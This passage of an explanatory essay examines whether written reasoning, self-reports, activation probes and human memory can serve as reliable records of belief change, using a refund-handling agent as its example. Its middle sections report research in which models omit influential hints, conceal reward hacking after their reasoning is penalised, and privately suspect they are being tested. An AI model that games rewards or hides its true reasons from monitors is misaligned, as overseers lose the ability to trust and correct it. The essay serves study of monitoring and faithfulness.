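An injected word is very different from a belief, though. Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues tested models with prompts that contradicted something they knew, for example by giving evidence that the capital of France is Rome. The researchers calculated the strength of each competing belief from the model's activations, sorted the results into three classes, and asked the model to predict the class from examples. Llama 3 70B was right 46 percent of the time for the belief it already held and 54 percent for the contrary one. Singh and colleagues then trained a simple classifier that saw only the model's input codes for two words, such as "France" and "Rome", and nothing that indicated a conflict. It scored 50 and 55 percent on the same two tasks. Llama's score is therefore not evidence that it had access to its beliefs, although it may have had some.

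Most introspection experiments lack this comparison. According to *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026), the only study with a truly independent observer of a model's visible output was about a sampling setting, not an internal state that researchers had altered.

Training may help models report more truthfully. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) describes a method that makes a model's reports depend more on the internal signal they are supposed to describe. These signals are much simpler than a belief about a customer's plan, but the researchers can check the causal path from signal to report, which they couldn't do from the reports alone.

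### Does written reasoning mention what changed the answer?

Reasoning models write out their thinking before they answer, not in reply to a later question, so it looks like a natural belief record. Researchers usually test it by asking a model a question, then asking it again with a hint such as "A Stanford professor believes the answer is A". If the model switches to A, the hint probably changed its answer, and the researchers check whether the reasoning mentions the hint.

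Turpin and colleagues found in 2023 that models justified their answers without acknowledging what had influenced them. In the same year, Lanham and colleagues cut a model's reasoning short or removed steps to test whether its answer depended on the missing parts. In 2025, Chen and colleagues tested reasoning models and found that they acknowledged relying on a hint less than 20 percent of the time, according to *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026).

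A larger set of results, in *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), covers 10,506 cases in which a hint influenced a reasoning model with public weights. The researchers checked the reasoning and the final answer separately:

| | Answer mentions the hint | Answer omits it |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning mentions the hint | 32.4% | 55.4% |
| Reasoning omits it | 0.5% | 11.8% |

A company that saved only its agent's answers would miss the hint in two thirds of these cases, while one that saved the reasoning would miss it in about one eighth. This looks much better than Chen's result, but the researchers counted keywords, so a model that writes "the professor says A, but let me check" would count as mentioning the hint even though it hasn't admitted relying on it.

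Some influences are also less likely than others to appear in a model's account of why its belief changed. *Lie to Me* (2026) found large differences between model families, but in every family the models were less likely to acknowledge hints that applied social pressure than hints that involved breaking rules. This matters at a refund desk, where social pressure is the main concern.

A model can also mention a hint that made no difference. *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) points out that this would be unfaithful too, so a method that makes models mention hints more often does not necessarily make them more truthful. On one set of 100 questions in *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026), the model gave the hinted answer 95 times, but in 37 of these cases it had given the same answer without the hint. Adding the hint also sharply reduced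 the number of reasoning steps that affected the answer, though a reader who judged the reasoning by how sensible it looked would not have noticed that most of it no longer mattered.

Researchers have tried to train models to report such influences. Siegel and Turpin, in *Beyond the Black Box*, report that models almost always acknowledged their shortcuts after training on examples that acknowledged shortcuts. *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) describes a method in which researchers compare the model's answers with and without a cue to see whether it changed them, and a model then rewrites the reasoning to state the result. A company could similarly replay some refund cases without the decisive note and train the agent on what the replays showed.

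Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, instead reward reasoning that is informative about the model's output. Their method needs no labels, and it improved three models whose reasoning had become harder to monitor. But reasoning that predicts a model's answer well can still give the wrong reason for it.

### What happens when training rewards a clean record

It might seem easier to penalise an agent whenever its reasoning contains something improper, but the agent may then learn to leave it out. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes a passage from Google's October 2026 safety report on its model Gemini 4 Argon, about a training run that put direct pressure on a model's written reasoning. The passage gives figures for reward hacks, which earn a high score without solving the task as intended:

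| | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Words associated with reward hacking in the reasoning | Down 61% |
| Features of solutions associated with reward hacking | Up 26% |
| Share of reward hacks that the reasoning did not mention | From 11.2% to 36.4% |

Hacking apparently rose by 26 percent, but an auditor who counted suspicious words would have concluded that it had fallen by more than half. If so, for every 100 hacks at the start there were 126 at the end, and the number that went unmentioned rose from 11 to 46.

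This was a small run that did not contribute to any released model. But in a comparable Google run without this pressure on the reasoning, the model discussed hacks about as often at the end as at the beginning, so the pressure probably caused the model to stop discussing them.

Similarly, OpenAI's earlier *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) reports that penalising "bad thoughts" left most of the misbehaviour in place and made models hide their intent. The paper behind it, *CoT Monitoring*, adds that a small amount of such training did produce more capable and better-behaved agents, but the problems appeared under stronger training pressure. Google's policy, which thezvi quotes in *Gemini 4 Argon*, is to avoid training directly against the programs that monitor its models' reasoning.

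The same could happen to belief records. If the refund company marked its agent down for every record that cited an old note, the agent could improve its score either by checking the billing system or by still relying on the note without citing it. Only a replay would show which it had learned to do, so a company that rewards good records should score them against replays rather than on how they read.

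Even without such penalties, written reasoning may become a poorer record as models improve. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Pachocki and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) studied two warning signs: how well a model solves problems without writing out its reasoning, and how well it can control the reasoning it does write. Models that were better at predicting text in general did better without written reasoning, and reinforcement learning (training by reward) could increase models' control over what they wrote. The researchers expect monitoring to become harder as models grow more intelligent.

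### Changes of mind in a grid world

These experiments test whether a model mentions an influence that researchers planted. *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) instead examines changes of mind that arise while a model reasons. In its experiment, gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI, had to pick up a key, open a door and reach a goal in a nine-by-nine grid. The prompt contained the whole map at every step.

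The researchers interrupted the model's reasoning thousands of times and made it choose a direction immediately. At 7,084 of these points, from 46 decisions, they also asked it six questions in separate runs: whether there was a wall on each of its four sides, whether it had the key, and whether the door was open. Its preferred direction changed 682 times. Any of the six answers switched between right and wrong in only 14 of these cases, or 2.1 percent.

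The model switched from a best move to an inferior one 161 times. In 66 of these cases, it answered all six questions correctly both before and after the switch, so its reported beliefs don't explain the mistake. In 89 others, at least one answer was wrong both before and after, which may have contributed. In all three cases examined where the model walked into a wall, it correctly reported when asked that the way was blocked.

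The result does not show that 98 percent of the model's reports about its reasons were false, because nobody asked for its reasons. The six questions were about facts that stayed the same during each decision and that the model could read from the map at any time. Its view of the best route probably changed as it reasoned, but the questions did not cover that. The count also leaves out changes in confidence. If the model's credence that there was a wall to its left fell from 0.95 to 0.6, its answer would still count as correct, even though that drop would be an important entry in a belief record. The figure would also be easier to interpret alongside the rate at which answers changed when the preferred direction stayed the same.

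The result shows that a correct list of an agent's factual beliefs can still omit why it changed its mind. To explain a bad move, a record would also need the agent's beliefs about the consequences of each action. The replays of Mythos 5 showed a related problem, in which the model's answers about its target changed but its conduct didn't.

### How much an action departs from the agent's own beliefs

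Okcu and colleagues also measured the belief–action gap, which is how much worse an agent's action is than the best one available given what it believes. The refund desk provides a simple example. With the same costs as before, 1 unit for a wrong refusal and 9 for a wrong refund, and a credence of 0.75 that the customer is on the annual plan, the expected costs are:

paying: 0.25 × 9 = 2.25

refusing: 0.75 × 1 = 0.75

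If the agent pays, the gap is 2.25 − 0.75 = 1.5. This loss comes from acting against its own belief, and the agent could avoid it without better information about the customer. The remaining 0.75 comes from uncertainty, and the agent could avoid it by opening the billing system.

In the grid world, the researchers used probes to estimate the model's beliefs from its activations, and inferred from its choices how much it valued each position. The average gap fell from 0.47 when the model had to act at once to 0.27 after it had reasoned. Its estimated beliefs about the grid became less precise as it reasoned, so greater precision does not explain the improvement. The gap is only as reliable as the inference of the model's values from its choices.

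The written reasoning did influence what the model chose. When the researchers combined the prompt from one decision with the reasoning from another, the model gave a probability of 0.60 to 0.67 to the direction that matched the reasoning and 0.13 to 0.17 to the one that matched the prompt. Adding one sentence identifying the model's second choice as the correct direction always changed its choice when its confidence was below 0.7, and changed it 62.5 percent of the time when its confidence was at least 0.95.

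But the text is a poor guide to when the model decided. The model's preference typically settled about halfway through its reasoning. In almost all of the 753 decisions where the researchers could identify a sentence announcing the final choice, the preference had settled before that sentence, typically 523 tokens earlier. A belief record that dated decisions by these announcements would date them too late, and might attribute them to considerations the model wrote down after its preference had settled.

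### Can an imperfect report still predict behaviour?

A defender of self-reports could reply that the reports can be useful even if they don't explain an agent's behaviour. If a model's reports help predict its mistakes, a company could use them to decide when to stop the agent and check it.

Okcu and colleagues tested this on the same 46 decisions. The model preferred a best move at 5,283 points, and at 347 of them it switched to an inferior move within the next three sentences. The researchers tried to predict these switches and scored the predictions by the area under the precision–recall curve. This is roughly the share of predicted switches that occurred, averaged over thresholds from very strict to loose enough to catch every switch. Random predictions would score 0.066.

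The first prediction used how far the model had got in its reasoning, how confident it was in its current choice and how much its preferences had just shifted. It scored 0.273, and adding the model's answers to the factual questions raised the score to 0.334. The improvement of 0.061 has a 95 percent interval of 0.014 to 0.123, so it is probably real but could be very small. The result for predicting a switch in the next sentence was inconclusive.

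The defender is therefore right, within limits. The reports added information that the model's behaviour did not reveal, even though the answers themselves almost never changed at the moment of a switch. They may only have marked the positions that confused the model. A company could still use them to decide which refunds to hold for review, but it would have to run the replay to find out whether to correct the January note or retrain the agent.

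## Can beliefs be read from inside the model?

A belief record can use the agent's activations instead of relying on what the agent writes about itself. While the refund agent works, its developer can save these activations and search them for a state that represents "she is on the annual plan". If training had taught the agent to leave the January note out of its written reasoning, the activations might still reveal the note's influence. But someone has to translate the activations into propositions and check the translation. A company that rents access to a model usually can't see its activations, so this work falls to developers and people who use models with public weights.

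### Finding a fact in the network

Researchers use causal tracing to look for where a network stores a fact. In the best-known example, which Chalmers describes, Meng and colleagues (2022) gave the language model GPT-J the words "The Eiffel Tower is in", which it completes with "Paris". They corrupted the activations for "The Eiffel Tower" until the model no longer gave that answer. Then they restored the original activations in different places to see which ones brought "Paris" back. Apart from the last layer, a certain middle layer mattered most.

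Researchers check the result by editing that layer so that the model outputs "Rome". The edited model also generates advice to fly to Rome to see the Eiffel Tower, so the edit changes more than one sentence. But it does not complete the prompt "Rome has a tower called" with "the Eiffel Tower". A belief about where the tower is should work in both directions, so the method seems to find something tied to particular wordings.

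A probe identifies a state by its correlation with the facts, while causal tracing identifies one by its effect on the output. Kenneth Li and colleagues (2023) trained a network to play the board game Othello, then trained probes to tell from its activations whether, for example, there was a black tile on square e4. The probes succeeded, but a network can carry information that it never uses. To test whether this network used the information, the researchers changed the activations from the pattern for a black tile to the pattern for a white one, and the network then made moves that fit a board with a white tile on that square. This is one of the clearest cases of a belief-like state that researchers have both read and changed.

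The designer of such a probe has to choose what it looks for and which activations it reads. *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models* (2021) describes probes for models given text about small worlds, such as a row of beakers with coloured contents. For each beaker, the probe compared sentences describing every possible final state with the activations at the words that had introduced the beaker, and picked the sentence that fitted best. Reading only the activations at the latest word may not be enough. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) reports that when Llama 3.1 70B read about objects moving between boxes, its activations at the final token did not encode the contents of all the boxes. Activations recorded only at the moment of the refund could therefore miss some of what the agent had taken in earlier.

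### Who did what to whom

A belief record also has to show which items belong together. If a text says where two people live, a probe that detects two names and two countries doesn't show who lives where. Feng and colleagues (2024) addressed this with propositional probes. One probe finds names, another finds countries, and a third matches each name to its country, using a set of directions in the activations where connected items have similar values. The output is a list of propositions such as LivesIn(Greg, Italy), which the researchers can compare with the facts described in the text.

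In the refund case, "the customer told the agent about the plan" and "the agent told the customer about the plan" contain the same concepts, but her message would be independent evidence only in the first case. *A Bag of Concepts?* (Dawlah, McMillin and colleagues, 2026) tested whether probes can recover this kind of difference, using sentences that described, for instance, a doctor treating a nurse or a nurse treating a doctor. In three models, a probe on the full activations at the end of the sentence identified the roles correctly 98 to 99 percent of the time.

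The researchers then restricted the probe to the "workspace", a small part of the activations that *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* links to what a model can put into words. The workspace is attractive for monitoring because people can read it as a list of words. The probe was right only 57 to 59 percent of the time using the workspace alone, compared with 50 percent for guessing, and it did slightly better using a random part of the activations of the same size. An auditor who read the workspace would see "doctor", "nurse" and "treat" but would not learn who treated whom.

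Even the 98 percent accuracy holds only for pairs of people that the probe saw in training. When Dawlah and colleagues trained it on some pairs and tested it on a different one, such as driver and passenger, its accuracy at the end of the sentence fell to 28 percent. They attribute this worse-than-chance result to the way they set up the probe. They also tested it at the word for the person, where its accuracy was 59 to 64 percent. A probe trained on sentences about doctors and nurses would therefore be of little use for reading the beliefs of an agent that handles refunds.

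### What these methods leave out

Chalmers wants a running log of an AI system's attitudes, but thinks current methods fall short in three ways. Most require someone to choose the proposition in advance, causal tracing handles one fact at a time, and an ordinary probe must be trained separately for each proposition, on examples where the truth is known. The company could train a probe for "this customer is on the annual plan", but it would probably not think to train one for "nothing has changed since January", the assumption that led to the mistaken refund.

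Many methods also detect concepts rather than whole propositions. For example, a sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites the activations as a very long list of features, few of which are active at once. Researchers at Anthropic used one to find millions of features in Claude 3 Sonnet without choosing them beforehand. One feature responded to the Golden Gate Bridge, and when it was amplified, the model kept bringing up the bridge. But features for "refund", "customer" and "annual plan" could all be active whether the agent believed that the customer was owed a refund or believed that she was not.

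Finally, few methods separate belief from other attitudes. The agent may represent "she is on the annual plan" because it believes the statement, is working out what would follow if the statement were true, or has the goal of making it true. Chalmers sees no obvious way to extend probes from belief-like states to goals or probabilities.

### Conditions for calling a state a belief

Suppose that a probe does detect something whenever the agent processes a true sentence. To decide whether the state it detects deserves to be called a belief, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose four conditions, each of which a state can meet to a greater or lesser degree. They discuss a probe that Azaria and Mitchell built in 2023 to tell true statements from false ones:

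| Condition | What it requires | How the probe does |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | On questions where the model should know the answer, what the probe reads is mostly true | Over 80 percent on common facts |
| Coherence | A statement and its negation get opposite readings, and rewordings get the same one | Accuracy falls to 40–60 percent with negated statements |
| Uniformity | The same way of reading the state works across subjects | Doubtful, given results from similar probes |
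| Use | The model relies on the state to produce its output | Not established by the probe's accuracy |

Azaria and Mitchell's data contained statements such as "Penguins can fly" but no negations such as "Penguins cannot fly". When Herrmann and Levinstein added negations, the probe did about as well as guessing, even after some training on other negated sentences. In a belief record, such a probe could assign a credence of 0.96 to "she is on the annual plan" and 0.9 to "she is not on the annual plan", so a reader could not tell what the agent believed.

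Marks and Tegmark (2023) found that the direction in a model's activations that separates true from false statements can differ even between positive and negative statements about cities. A probe that works on one subject may therefore read the wrong direction on another.

High accuracy is weak evidence that a probe detects truth, because truth coincides with other properties on any usable set of test questions. "Paris is the capital of France" is true, but it is also easy to verify online and widely believed, and a probe could be detecting either of those properties. A probe with coherent outputs could still be tracking what most Westerners believe, since those beliefs are also roughly coherent. It helps to test whether the model uses the signal that the probe detects. Marks and Tegmark changed the supposed truth signal and checked whether the model then misjudged statements.

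Herrmann and Levinstein require accuracy even though the purpose here is to catch mistakes like the refund agent's. They argue that researchers should first establish a method on beliefs that are probably true and then extend it to false ones. That is sensible, but it depends mostly on uniformity, because the company would be relying on the probe to detect false beliefs, where nobody had been able to test it.

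### Following a credence while a model reasons

Herrmann and Levinstein leave open how a model's beliefs at one time should relate to its beliefs at another. A belief record needs this information most, and researchers have since begun to collect it. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict a reasoning model's final answer to a multiple-choice question from its activations so far. At each step, the probe gives a probability for each of the four options. Probes that used a single token's activations performed near chance, so they used attention probes, which combine activations from all the tokens up to that point and learn which to weight most.

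They compared the probe with another language model that read the written reasoning and reported when the reasoning had reached an answer. On MMLU-Redux, a set of mostly factual questions, the probe could predict DeepSeek-R1's answer long before the other model could. In 215 of 522 cases, the probe gave the final answer a probability of at least 90 percent at every step. For example, when asked what the term "New World Order" meant, DeepSeek-R1 wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, while the probe's probability for the final answer stayed above 90 percent. On GPQA-Diamond, a harder set of science questions, the probe and the other model improved at about the same rate.

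The probe was well calibrated, meaning that its probabilities closely matched how often it was right. On the factual questions, stopping DeepSeek-R1 as soon as the probe reached 95 percent confidence saved 68 percent of the tokens and kept 97 percent of the original accuracy.

Written steps in which the model reconsidered, backtracked or had a sudden realisation were about twice as common in cases where the probe was not confident throughout. But these steps did not reliably coincide with jumps in the probe's reading. DeepSeek-R1 was twice as likely to reconsider shortly after a jump on the factual questions, but not on the science questions. In another model, GPT-OSS, the written change tended to come before the jump. The results also depended heavily on how large a jump the researchers counted and how many steps they allowed between the jump and the written change. An auditor can therefore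 use the written reasoning as a sign that the model was unsure, but not to determine when its belief changed.

### Commitment before the answer

A trained probe might pick up hints that the model itself does not use. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Does a Language Model Commit?*, avoid this by using the model's own probabilities for what it would write next. At each token, they calculate how likely the model would be to state each answer if it had to do so immediately:

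δ = ln P(states "yes") − ln P(states "no")

This is a credence in log-odds, limited to two answers in a given wording. The model counts as committed from the first token at which δ favours its eventual answer by at least 2, a credence of 0.88, and after which δ never changes sides. The lead is the number of tokens between that point and the written answer. Zhang and colleagues measured it for Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on simple arithmetic questions, and repeated the test with more tightly controlled output formats:

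| Question | Average lead, main test | Average lead, stricter test |
|---|---|---|
| Is a + b + c + d even? | 17.4 tokens | 3.5 tokens |
| The same, with a reworded prompt | 19.7 | 4.7 |
| The same, answered "affirmative" or "negative" | 17.2 | 4.2 |
| Is a + b greater than c + d? | 31.1 | 13.7 |

In the main test, the model reached its answer after 37 to 54 tokens on average, so the longer leads cover a good part of the response. The shorter leads are less impressive. The original template for the first question makes the model write "even" or "odd" a few tokens before its verdict, so a lead of 3.5 tokens could mean only that the model had already written the answer in another form.

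A model can also be committed to an answer that is wrong. On the comparison question, the model was committed to eight of its wrong answers an average of 19 tokens before giving them. This is useful for a belief record because the company wants to know what the agent was going to do, including its mistakes.

The main difficulty is that a commitment can be dated only afterwards, because by definition δ must never change sides again. Zhang and colleagues tried a simple live rule, counting the model as committed once δ was at least 2 in either direction and had favoured the same side for three tokens. On the even-or-odd questions, the side δ favoured at that point matched the final answer only 51 to 52 percent of the time. Rules tuned to each type of question were right in 89 to 100 percent of new cases, but they tested each rule on fewer than 30 responses. Stopping a refund before the agent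 pays it requires a live rule, while an investigator can use the more reliable date found afterwards.

Probes could also recover δ from the activations, with correlations of 0.93 to 0.96 on the even-or-odd questions. For a probe trained on other versions of the prompt, the correlation fell to about 0.4 on the reworded one. A company that changed its agent's instructions would therefore have to retest its probes and probably retrain them.

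### Translating activations into sentences

All of these measurements need a fixed list of answers, but a natural language autoencoder does not. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes the method, which uses two copies of a model. One copy describes a single activation in words, and the other tries to reconstruct the activation from that description alone. Both copies are trained to make the reconstruction as close as possible, on the assumption that a description that preserves the information is likely to be informative. The reconstructions captured 60 to 80 percent of the variation in the activations.

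This partly answers Chalmers's complaints. Nobody has to choose the proposition beforehand, and the output consists of sentences, which can express that the model suspects or plans something. When an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 answered an English message in Russian, the descriptions suggested that it had become fixated on the idea that the user's first language was Russian. This led the researchers to the source of the belief, which was faulty training data that paired translated English prompts with untranslated replies.

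The descriptions can also reveal suspicions that a model does not mention. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that in a test of destructive behaviour, the descriptions showed signs in 16 percent of cases that Claude thought it was being tested, although Claude never wrote this. The figure was 26 percent on a programming benchmark and under 1 percent in ordinary conversations, as one would expect if the method works. However, the copy that writes the descriptions is itself a capable model, and it might infer from the content of an activation that the text comes from a test even if the original model did not.

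The training rewards a description only for helping with the reconstruction, whether or not it is true. Some descriptions mention phrases that are not in the text, though Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that these errors usually fit the general theme. For example, a description of a passage about a royal dynasty might name a king whom the passage never mentions. Claims that recur across neighbouring tokens are more often true. For the refund agent, a description might correctly convey that the agent was thinking about a subscription but get the most important detail, the plan, wrong.

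Anthropic also tested whether the descriptions help an auditor find a motive that researchers had trained into a model. When the auditor had no access to the training data, the descriptions raised its success rate from less than 3 percent to between 12 and 15 percent, but it still failed most of the time. The method also takes a lot of compute, because it generates hundreds of tokens to describe each activation. Describing every token of a 1,000-token piece of reasoning would take several hundred thousand tokens.

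### What a trace of states cannot explain

Suppose the company has a perfect probe, and the agent's credence in the annual plan rises from 0.60 to 0.93 as it reads the January note. The trace shows when the belief changed, but not whether the cause was the words "annual plan", the customer's name, or a conclusion the agent had been working towards since her message. It also doesn't show whether the belief affected the payment.

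Removing the note from the input would show whether it affected the agent's decision, but not whether it did so by changing the belief. To test that, the developer can intervene on the activations, leaving the note in place and resetting only the state that represents the belief to its earlier value. If the agent then refuses the refund, the note worked through that belief. If it still pays, either the note had its effect some other way, perhaps by making the agent skip the billing system, or the agent would have paid without the note.

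A state that is easy to read may have little influence, so researchers have to test its influence. Zhang and colleagues looked for attention heads, the components that move information between tokens, whose output best predicted δ. Some had correlations as high as 0.97, but adjusting the most predictive heads did not change δ more than adjusting random ones. Dawlah and colleagues found the opposite in one model, Gemma-3-27B-IT. Their probe could barely read the roles from the workspace, but deleting the ten most active workspace directions at the word for the person cut the model's accuracy on who did what from 99 to 74 percent. Deleting random directions barely reduced accuracy.

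So far, most edits of this kind are weak. When Zhang and colleagues pushed the activations towards the other answer, δ moved the intended way in 68 percent of cases, but only by 0.12 on average, and it needed to move about 2.6 to favour the other answer. None of the model's written answers changed. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had more success with a rhyme. They took a description of Claude planning to end a line with "rabbit" and replaced "rabbit" with "mouse" throughout. They then converted both versions back into activations and added the difference to the model's activations. The edit worked about half the time.

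A failed edit is therefore hard to interpret. Dawlah and colleagues could not change which person their models treated as the one acting, but their edits may just have been too weak, since a separate check, in which they tried to swap one person for another, also failed in all three models. Before concluding that the agent's belief about the plan had no effect on the refund, the developer would need to show that the same edit changes the agent's answer when it is asked directly which plan the customer is on.

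## How well do people know that they have changed their minds?

A developer who saves a model's activations can later search them for what the model believed at the time. Nobody can do this for a person, so someone who kept no notes has to rely on memory. Psychologists have tested such memories since the 1970s by asking people for an opinion, getting them to change it, and then asking what they used to think.

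### Remembering an abandoned belief

Wolfe and Williams (2018), in *Poor metacognitive awareness of belief change*, asked American students to rate from 1 to 9 how much they believed that spanking is an effective way to discipline a child. They invited back only students with clear views (1 to 3 or 7 to 9). Seven to eleven weeks later, 128 of these students read a randomly assigned article of about 1,900 words that used research to argue for one side. They then rated their belief again and, on a separate sheet, tried to reproduce their answer from the start of the semester.

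The averages were as follows, with the believers' scores reversed so that 1 is the firmest view and 5 means unsure:

| Article | First belief | Belief after reading | First belief as recalled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Against the student's view | 2.23 | 4.02 | 3.58 |
| For the student's view | 2.06 | 2.48 | 2.48 |

Students who read an article against their view changed that view by 1.79 points and misremembered their old view by 1.35 points in the same direction, about three quarters of the change. A second experiment with 117 students gave almost the same result (1.74 and 1.30). Students who remembered the article better did not recall their old views more accurately.

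Some of the shift occurred because people chosen for extreme answers tend to give milder ones the next time. Even students whose article supported their view ended up 0.42 points less certain, both in their current belief and in their memory of the original one. Subtracting this leaves a shift of 0.93 points in memory, against 1.37 in belief, which is still a large bias. The topic also made forgetting easy. Wolfe and Williams chose it partly because few students had children or firm views on it, and they acknowledge that some may have made up their first answer on the spot. People may remember a long-held conviction better.

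*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes a more dramatic effect, which George Goethals and Richard Reckman found in 1973. High-school students gave their opinions on 30 social issues, including busing children to racially integrate schools. One or two weeks later, groups of three students who agreed about busing discussed it with a fourth, who was secretly working for the researchers and argued persistently for the other side. Most of the students who had favoured busing came to oppose it. When asked for their original opinion, and reminded that the researchers had it on file, they recalled having been against busing all along. On average, they remembered being more opposed than the students who really had opposed it. Students in a control group recalled their opinions accurately, so the passage of time cannot explain the errors. None of the students who had changed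 sides said that the discussion had changed their view.

One explanation is that people work out their old beliefs from what they think now instead of recalling them, and assume, usually correctly, that they have not changed much. If so, asking people whether they have changed their minds is a poor way to find out. Wolfe and Williams point to studies in which people read arguments on both sides of a controversy. The readers often said their views had become more extreme, but ratings taken before and after reading mostly did not confirm this.

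### When the outcome is known

Memory also shifts when people learn how something turned out, which is called hindsight bias. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff published the first experiments on it in 1975, and a medical journal later reprinted the paper as *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003). His participants, students in Israel, read short descriptions of unfamiliar events, such as an 1814 campaign between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, and gave a probability for each of four outcomes. One group did not know the outcome. Each of the four other groups read that a different outcome had happened.

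| Outcome of the campaign | Probability given without knowing the outcome | Probability given by those told it had happened |
|---|---|---|
| British victory | 33.8% | 57.2% |
| Gurkha victory | 21.3% | 38.4% |
| Stalemate, no peace settlement | 32.3% | 48.0% |
| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12.3% | 27.0% |

Fischhoff made 24 such comparisons across all the events. In every one, people who were told an outcome assigned it a higher probability, by 10.8 percentage points on average. Being told the outcome about doubled the odds they gave it, a shift of about 3 decibans on the scale used for weighing evidence.

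People can reasonably rate an outcome as more likely after learning that it happened, because the outcome is evidence about how likely it was. In a second experiment, Fischhoff therefore told people the outcome and asked them to answer as they would have without knowing it. Their answers still shifted by 9.2 points. When he asked a third group to guess the answers of students who did not know the outcome, the shift was 8.7 points.

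Knowing the outcome also changed which facts people thought were important. The description mentioned that British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses". People who did not know the outcome rated this fact's relevance at 4.28 on a scale from 1 to 7, while those who believed the British had won rated it at 5.78. When Fischhoff asked people to ignore the British victory, they still thought they would have seen that the fact mattered. Someone who fills in the "decisive evidence" field of a belief record after the event is therefore likely to name whatever fits the outcome.

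In these experiments, people imagined what they would have thought. Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth also tested real memories, by asking people for predictions just before President Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union in 1972. Two weeks to six months after the trips, the same people tried to recall their predictions. They remembered giving higher probabilities than they actually had to events they believed had happened, and lower ones to events they believed had not. Hindsight can also make people remember being less optimistic than they were. Nir and Far's *Hindsight Bias*, a popular article, cites a survey of 705 founders of failed start-ups. Before the failures, 77.3 percent had expected success, but only 58 percent later remembered expecting it.

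Attempts to repeat the 1975 experiments have had mixed results. FORRT's database entry *Hindsight is not equal to foresight* lists three. Chen and colleagues (2021) repeated the second experiment with 890 people and found a clear effect of 0.60 standard deviations. Pinto (2024) found no significant difference between judgments made with and without knowledge of the outcome. Seda and colleagues (2025) concluded that the original result has low replicability.

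People may also be better at setting an outcome aside than Fischhoff thought. In *Pragmatic, constructive, and reconstructive memory influences on the hindsight bias*, participants who knew the outcome initially gave it an average probability of 58.85 percent. When the researchers then asked them to estimate it as if they did not know the outcome, the average fell to 49.22 percent, a drop as large as the usual hindsight bias. Part of the bias may therefore come from how people understand the question.

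People's memory of what they expected seems to be separate from their sense of how foreseeable the outcome was. *Older and younger adults' hindsight bias after positive and negative outcomes* reports that people rated outcomes as less foreseeable and less inevitable once they knew them, the reverse of the usual finding. Yet their recollections of what they had expected still moved towards what had happened. Being surprised by an event therefore doesn't protect a person from misremembering her forecast.

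### The reasons people give

A record should also state why a belief changed, and people are often wrong about that even immediately afterward. In one of Nisbett and Wilson's studies, 52 shoppers compared four identical pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row and said which was the best quality. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left, but nobody mentioned its position, and nearly everyone denied that it could have mattered.

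In another study, 81 students memorised pairs of words and then answered apparently unrelated questions. Those who had learned "ocean–moon", for example, were more likely to name Tide when asked for a detergent. Across eight pairs, learning the pair raised the share of students who gave the expected answer from 10 to 20 percent. The students hardly ever mentioned the word pairs as a reason for their answers. They said instead that Tide was the best-known brand, or that their mothers used it.

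People also credit influences that had no effect. Nisbett and Wilson had 152 students read an episode from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a baby drowns, with or without a passage about the baby's messy crib. The passage made no measurable difference to the emotional impact, but 86 percent of those who had read it said it had increased the impact. Students who saw the passage only afterwards predicted much the same effect.

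Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain their judgments as an outsider would, by asking themselves what would plausibly cause such a judgment. On this view, people are right when the real cause is obvious. Language models may explain their own behaviour the same way.

The evidence does not fully support the conclusion. The word-pair figures imply that about half of the students who gave an expected answer after learning the word pair would have given it anyway, so they were right not to mention the pair. The shoppers may have examined the stockings from left to right and favoured the last pair they examined, as Nisbett and Wilson suggest. If so, a shopper who said that the last pair felt best could have been describing her experience correctly without knowing what caused it.

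Nisbett and Wilson concede that some participants may have denied an influence to avoid looking foolish, and that their studies don't show that people could never accurately report what influenced them. *Subjects' access to cognitive processes* (1981) argues that Nisbett and Wilson reviewed earlier research selectively and that participants may have been responding to what the situation seemed to demand. It also objects to their comparison of participants with outside observers, because even when both give the same explanation, the participant may know it through introspection while the observer has only guessed correctly.

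These objections don't solve the practical problem. Nisbett and Wilson had to compare many shoppers to show that position affected their choices, and someone writing about a single decision of her own can't make that comparison. The reason she writes down is best treated as a hypothesis about what moved her, though it also records what she thought her reason was when she wrote it.

### Defending an answer one never gave

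In 2005, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues in Sweden found a way to test people's explanations without guessing the true cause. They showed 120 people pairs of photographs of faces and asked which face was more attractive. The experimenter then gave them the photograph they had chosen and asked for their reasons, but in three of the 15 rounds he used sleight of hand to give them the other one. People noticed at most 26 percent of these switches. In the rest they usually explained a choice they had not made, and some mentioned features that only the wrong face had. The researchers called this choice blindness.

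Hall, Johansson and Thomas Strandberg did the same with moral opinions in 2012. People rated statements on a questionnaire attached to a clipboard, and a hidden strip of paper then reversed the meaning of two of them. When they read their answers back, 69 percent missed at least one reversal, and many argued fluently for the opposite of what they had marked a few minutes earlier.

Some of these people may have noticed and kept quiet out of politeness, or assumed that they had misread the question. The stakes were also low, and forgetting which of two similar faces one picked is less serious than forgetting a conviction. But the questionnaire experiment bears directly on belief records, because the altered sheet was in effect a false record. People trusted it over their own memory and supplied reasons to match. A diary or database that someone else can edit could mislead its owner in the same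 way, so a record has to be hard to alter as well as stored outside the owner's head.

### How people keep such records

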